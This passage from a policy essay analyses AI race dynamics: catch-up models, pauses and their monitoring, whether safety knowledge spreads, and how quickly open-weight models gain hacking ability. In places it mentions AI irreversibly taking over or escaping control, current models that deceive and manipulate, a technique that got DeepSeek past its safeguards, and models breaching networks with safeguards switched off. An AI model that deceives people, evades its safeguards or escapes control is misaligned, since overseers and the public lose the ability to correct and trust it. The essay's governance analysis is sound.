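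Gan chose these values to match an example from the AI Futures Project, which offered its figures as an illustration. In the example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If outside assessors cap each company's risk, that chance falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

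The next table shows some of Gan's results when a follower races six months behind. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish this stretch ends the danger from the other, for example by defending against its AI. The last column assumes that both programmes run to the end.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both run to the end |
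|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

A pause helps much less if the leader does no safety research during it. The cap on monthly risk does worse than racing because it slows the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up and takes the same risks with less safety knowledge.

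The AI Futures Project argues instead that the slowdown should come late, because moving fast is riskier then and more capable AI can help with the safety work. Both arguments may be right. Time late in development is probably worth more to a leader with no close rival, but a leader with a close rival cannot slow down then without letting the rival catch up when moving fast is riskiest.

### A pause on both sides

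If the leader and the follower both stop, the gap stays constant and the pause can last longer than the safety lead. Under the AI Futures Project's main proposal, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to slow development until the world is ready for superintelligence, since people cannot prevent it altogether.

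Each country then has to worry that the other will secretly restart. Each has as long to notice and respond as the other would need to catch up, and Gan shows that this time shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Chips keep accumulating, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
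| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The simple formula gives nearly the same result. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research capacity doubles every year, so u halves each year. Halving u from 3.9 to 1.95 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and halving it again cuts the time to 5.1 months.

Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive and compares its cost with what each country gains from the agreement. In the main example, an agreement is worth its cost for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on how much each country values survival and control, and Gan says there is no evidence for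 choosing those values. In the equations, the window shrinks whenever compute keeps growing.

A follower that relies less on learning from the leader leaves less time for safety work. A follower six months behind that had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from it would catch up in 4.4 months. It would take less than six months because it now has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

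The response time may matter less than these figures suggest. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader still finishes first because it restarts with far more compute. The follower's breach is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it allows an attack. The AI Futures Project warns that if the agreement collapsed, both countries could use their stockpiled chips all at once, and AI might then advance faster than it would have without a pause.

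### How the size of a lead changes safety choices

The analysis so far assumes that the leader can freely choose how to use its lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models how careful teams would choose to be while racing to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Here e measures enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory.

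Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its payoff. It holds back only if s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e) × s, so the leader can afford at most:

s = Δ ÷ e

The leader can be completely safe once its lead, Δ, reaches e, which measures how much rivals hate losing. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 reduces the chance to 40 percent, and a lead of 0.5 removes it. This supports Anthropic's view that a neck-and-neck race is dangerous, and it shows that a lead helps less when rivals hate losing more.

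In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have e = 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one-half. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. A team that knows it is barely behind can win for certain with a small cut in safety, so the leader has to cut too. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning with the same cut.

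In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model how countries choose safety levels when they know different amounts about one another's capabilities. They also study how risk depends on the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small advantage wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the smallest advantage wins everything. If luck also played a part, a small cut in safety would not guarantee victory, even against a rival whose capability everyone knew.

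*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that in a 2026 two-firm model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for both firms to keep to a slower pace. A firm that can't see its rival's progress may suspect that the rival has not slowed down. Evidence of a rival's exact position may therefore be useful in a long agreement, even if it is dangerous in a single short race.

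Armstrong and colleagues also leave out diffusion. If followers learn from the leader, a leader that cuts corners to move faster also speeds up its rivals, which reduces what it gains by cutting corners.

### When the nearest rival is at home

A lead over Chinese labs is of little use to an American company if another American company is right behind it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Domestic rivals have similar amounts of compute and can rely on their own research, so the leader gains little extra time from diffusion fading. In Gan's model, a rival with equal compute that was three months behind would catch up in about two and a half months.

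Gan's companion paper estimates how much competition between American labs matters. In its model, three competing labs go from automated coding to AI that beats top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share of compute for research at all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Each lab races because arriving first wins customers, but all the labs share the danger it adds. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly. The 18 months is an input, because Gan chose the strength of the labs' response to the prize for arriving first so that they would put half their compute into research. The gap between acting alone and acting together is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

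The lead over China therefore belongs to the country as a whole, and the government would have to organise its use for safety work. Amodei notes that some useful agreements between companies face legal obstacles and need government support. In September 2026, five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

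Anthropic has nevertheless tried slowing down alone, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 November. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

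In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that postponing the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay. Research continues while the run waits, so most of the progress goes ahead. He expects more from a rule that labs must wait before using a new model in their own research, and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

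### What a lab could do with the time

Time helps only if there is something useful to study. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then could not deceive, manipulate or act coherently in the world. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them.

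A pause today would not let researchers study problems that only appear in stronger models. A lab might have to keep advancing to find them, which would use up none of its lead but add no time for safety work. The AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late follows from this. As a compromise, a lab could build a stronger model, withhold it from customers and capability research, and let safety researchers work on it for months. The waiting period does part of this, since the lab has the new model but can't yet use it to build the next one.

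Lifland objects that a lead buys far too little time. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and that a lead over China provides a year at most, so it regards an international agreement as probably necessary. Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risk very small, and he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Catch-up models estimate how many months a leader has, but they can't estimate how many months safety work needs.

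A leader may also prefer to spend its lead on more capability. Its customers, investors and researchers all want the next model, and the catch-up models include no incentive to do anything else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that a lab at the front can pull others towards safer practice, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, which is one reason the AI Futures Project wants auditors inside the companies to verify how they use their compute.

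Even a sincere lab may find it hard to separate safety research from capability research, since work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore require labs to publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results from research that uses their safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

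### Whether safety knowledge spreads

If the leader finishes its safety work and a follower then builds an equally capable model without it, the danger remains. This is why a 12-month pause in Gan's simulation cuts the chance of catastrophe to 29 percent if the first to finish ends the danger, but only to 94 percent if both programmes run to the end. In the second case, the result depends heavily on how much the follower knows about safety:

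| Follower's safety knowledge | Full-speed race | After the leader's 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Grows half as fast as the leader's normal rate | 99% | 94% |
| Grows at the leader's normal rate | 94% | 62% |
| Grows half as fast, and the follower adopts half of the leader's progress | 94% | 47% |

If safety knowledge spreads, the leader's months of safety work also protect the follower's models. Amodei's hopes for Anthropic depend on this spread. He argues that other companies can adopt published safety methods, and that competition for staff and customers gives them a reason to.

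Safety methods will probably spread more slowly than capabilities. Copying a better training method improves a follower's model, but copying a safety method may make the model slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests. Monitoring a model while it works takes compute, which followers have less of. Distillation doesn't solve this either, because a follower chooses which of the leader's answers to train on and can leave out the refusals.

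Most of the available evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the labs concerned, though it cites outside tests. Anthropic reports that as of last year only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. DeepSeek had released its first reasoning model only about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. But its safeguards still lagged behind American ones when it released R1-0528 in May 2025, even though American labs had published a good deal about how they train models to refuse.

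These tests cover misuse, while Gan's model mainly concerns loss of control. Followers may have more reason to copy the leader on loss of control, because a lab loses little when a stranger misuses its model but would be among the first to suffer if its own model escaped its control. Leaders can also make copying easier, for example through an agreement that requires both sides to do the same safety research and share the results. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause on both sides, this requirement cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent and keeps the agreement worthwhile for about six months longer.

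## How long dangerous capabilities can be kept from spreading

A leading lab that withholds a dangerous capability, or sells it only behind safeguards, protects people until someone less careful has it too. Governments worry most about capabilities that could help a malicious person break into important computer systems or make a pathogen. Such a person could get one of these capabilities from a rival lab that guards its model badly, from a developer that publishes its model's weights, or by joining a small group that trains its own model. These routes open at different times, sometimes years apart.

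### Rival labs, public weights and small groups

A rival lab may need only weeks to match a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability in two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). But both companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for abuse and cut off customers. Unless somebody steals the weights, a capability that only a few such companies have is still fairly well contained.

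A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them.

A small group could train its own model only after the cost has fallen a long way. Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train when a leader first has it, and that the cost falls tenfold a year. It will cost $10 million after two years, which a start-up could afford, and $100,000 after four, which a small group could. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

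| Yearly fall in training cost | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These rates span the estimates of how fast the compute needed to match an older model falls. Even at the faster rates, a small group would probably take longer than the times in the table, because the figures cover only the final training run. The group would also need skilled people, data and compute for experiments.

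Public weights usually spread a capability much sooner than falling training costs do. If the best open-weight developer trails the leader by six months and publishes at once, anyone can download a model with the capability 18 months before its training cost falls to $10 million and three and a half years before it falls to $100,000. Running the model is cheap too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

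When a model's weights become public depends on the developer's decision as well as on technical progress. Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August 2026 but at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It also held the weights back for two weeks for safety testing, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai could have held the weights longer or never published them.

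One cautious developer can delay the public release of model weights only until the next capable developer publishes its own. If Z.ai had waited six months and a lab two months behind had published as soon as it caught up, the delay would have been two months. Several Chinese labs take turns in the lead, so another lab is rarely far behind.

### How quickly hacking skills spread

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. The capability therefore stayed out of public hands for about six months,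 and defenders had a head start of a little under five months.

Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 had only partly caught up. It scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5.

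Independent testers put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at between four and seven months:

- In July, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. Open models in 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.
- CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a model from February. Its overall ability matched one from December 2025.
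- Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports.
- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported the results of Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete has been doubling every 5.7 months. The best open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

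The testers disagree about whether hacking skills spread faster than other abilities. CAISI estimates a lag two months shorter for hacking than overall, while Epoch estimates a longer lag for hacking than the four months it estimated for general ability in May. The April jump may explain some of the disagreement, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before it. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would copy the jump as quickly. Epoch's hacking estimate may be out of date, because Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early results suggested might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

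Whatever the exact lag, a head start helps only if defenders' fixes reach users in time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the days between a browser maker publishing the code of a fix and sending the update to users. In experiments at Epoch AI that imitated an unsophisticated attacker, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no company's safeguards stopped the model.

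An attacker would need to spend more than the $1,000, because the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preparing a realistic test environment. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until release and to release them faster.

The Firefox experiments show that defenders' head start also creates a risk. Attackers can use every published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, so defenders who find and fix thousands of flaws also help attackers locate thousands. Users whose software updates automatically are exposed for days, but an organisation that installs updates once a year is exposed for months.

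Lambert, the Olmo 3 researcher, argued in the autumn that such fears were exaggerated. A month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of harm and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still expects more incidents rather than a sudden change in kind, but he is nervous about that prediction and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

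Defenders had almost five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 became public, so Lambert's evidence can't show what would have happened without that time. The October wave is ambiguous too, because both defenders and attackers were using AI to find flaws.

Frontier models have since advanced. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open models again follow four to seven months later, one could do the same between April and July 2027, or sooner if the lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra's release.

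### Keeping the capability away from attackers

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a nonproliferation policy for AI, modelled on efforts to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. It aims to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from ever getting models that could help them cause a catastrophe. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, divides the plan into three parts: governments track advanced chips, developers secure their weights against theft, and developers build safeguards into their models.

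Safeguards work while a company controls its model, and good security prevents theft, the fastest way for a rival to catch up. Neither stops a follower from training its own model and publishing it. Over the long run, keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading therefore depends on controlling chips.

Toner objects that the comparison with uranium fails because AI capabilities take less and less compute to develop. If advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb, inspectors would at first have to watch only large stockpiles, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Compute requirements for AI are falling quickly. If they fall tenfold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take 1,000 in two years and 10 in four. After little more than two years, it would fall below the threshold of about 750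 H100 chips in the American rule on remote access.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, nuclear controls also took great effort, including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They worked as well as they did partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner's objection is decisive against any plan to permanently prevent small groups from training a model, but small groups are rarely the first to make a capability public. The labs that publish near-frontier models still need large clusters, so chip limits can slow them, though only modestly. In the earlier example, a chip limit lengthened the lag by a little over two months in two years.

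Persuading developers not to publish their weights would gain far more time. If every capable developer kept its weights private and secure, the delay would depend on how fast training costs fell, and would grow from about half a year to perhaps two to four years. But a single developer's refusal would undo this gain, and the developers are in several countries. Chinese labs publish the best open models, and American companies publish too. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December.

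Governments have so far put little pressure on these decisions. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that it does not yet cover open ones. Withholding weights would also have drawbacks, because organisations use open models to keep their data private, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself during a breach.

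### Using the delay to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows. It proposes putting more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability once it has spread.

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which everyone can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, get the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after large attacks. Toner still favours short, targeted delays because they lengthen the buffer. She thinks many supporters of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own view.

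In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Pilz advise leading developers to warn governments about a new dangerous capability and supply defensive tools before weaker developers can reproduce it. They also note that by the time a follower reaches one dangerous capability, the leader may have a worse one, in which case defenders would have to prepare for the new capability while still dealing with the old one.

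If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to defenders on the day its staff got it, defenders would have had six more weeks of head start. That is about as much time as the chip limit in the base case adds to the lag in its first year. Anthropic may have needed some of those weeks to check that the model was safe to share. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that American labs often take months to release a model, while Chinese labs keep improving theirs. If defenders have to wait for the release, those months shorten their head start.

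How much a longer buffer helps depends on how quickly people can make vulnerable systems safe. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems become safe every h months. The table shows the share still vulnerable when the weights become public, for buffers of three weeks, five months and seven months.

| Time for half of systems to become safe | Five-month buffer | Seven-month buffer | Three-week buffer |
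|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 1% | 62% |
| 6 months | 56% | 45% | 92% |
| 12 months | 75% | 67% | 96% |

For the slowest organisations, two more months reduce the vulnerable share from 75 to 67 percent, while adapting twice as fast reduces it to 56 percent. This supports Toner's emphasis on preparation. A critic of open models quoted by The Next Web similarly says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

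Adaptation looks weakest in the last column, where AI speeds up both research and the spread of ideas tenfold and the base-case lag is three weeks. Hospitals and power companies would not speed up tenfold, so hardly any of them would be ready. Toner concedes that her strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. She also limits the strategy to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

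### Which capabilities favour denial and which favour adaptation

Denying attackers a dangerous capability can work for a long time when they need ever more compute to stay dangerous. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include attacks whose danger depends on how many targets they hit, how fast they move and how well they adapt to active defenders. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can run far fewer attacks at once, and an attacker with last year's model may lose to a defender with this year's. Toner similarly argues that export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but can limit who assembles the hundreds of thousands needed at the frontier.

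Adaptation is probably the better strategy when the harm depends on passing a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention reproducing a software flaw, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through important steps towards a biological weapon. Once a model can do these things reliably, further improvement adds little danger. Followers with small budgets eventually reach such thresholds, as they do on other bounded measures, so controls only delay them.

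Hacking includes both fixed thresholds and contests. Attacking a browser that has not been updated is close to a fixed threshold, and an open model can already do it. Breaking into a bank whose defenders are watching is a contest, in which a leader with better models and more chips can keep an advantage. The lag of four to seven months that AISI found may not apply to such contests, because its simulated networks had no active defenders. The spread of a capability also does not determine who gains from it. One model may be better at finding flaws and another at repairing them, and Fogelson and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how the two interact.

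The hardest cases are capabilities that become dangerous at a fixed threshold and are difficult to defend against. Heim and Pilz suggest that biology may include such cases, because even a superior model might not protect people against a new pathogen. They want governments to look for these capabilities early and prepare ways to delay their spread substantially, including tighter control of compute. Judging by the table of training costs, even a successful effort might delay small groups by only a few years.

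Governments could spend those years on defences that work no matter who has the model. Toner suggests universal flu vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring of outbreaks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening also works by denying access, but to a physical material that someone with a downloaded model still needs to get. She judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so they can't show how long that buffer lasts.
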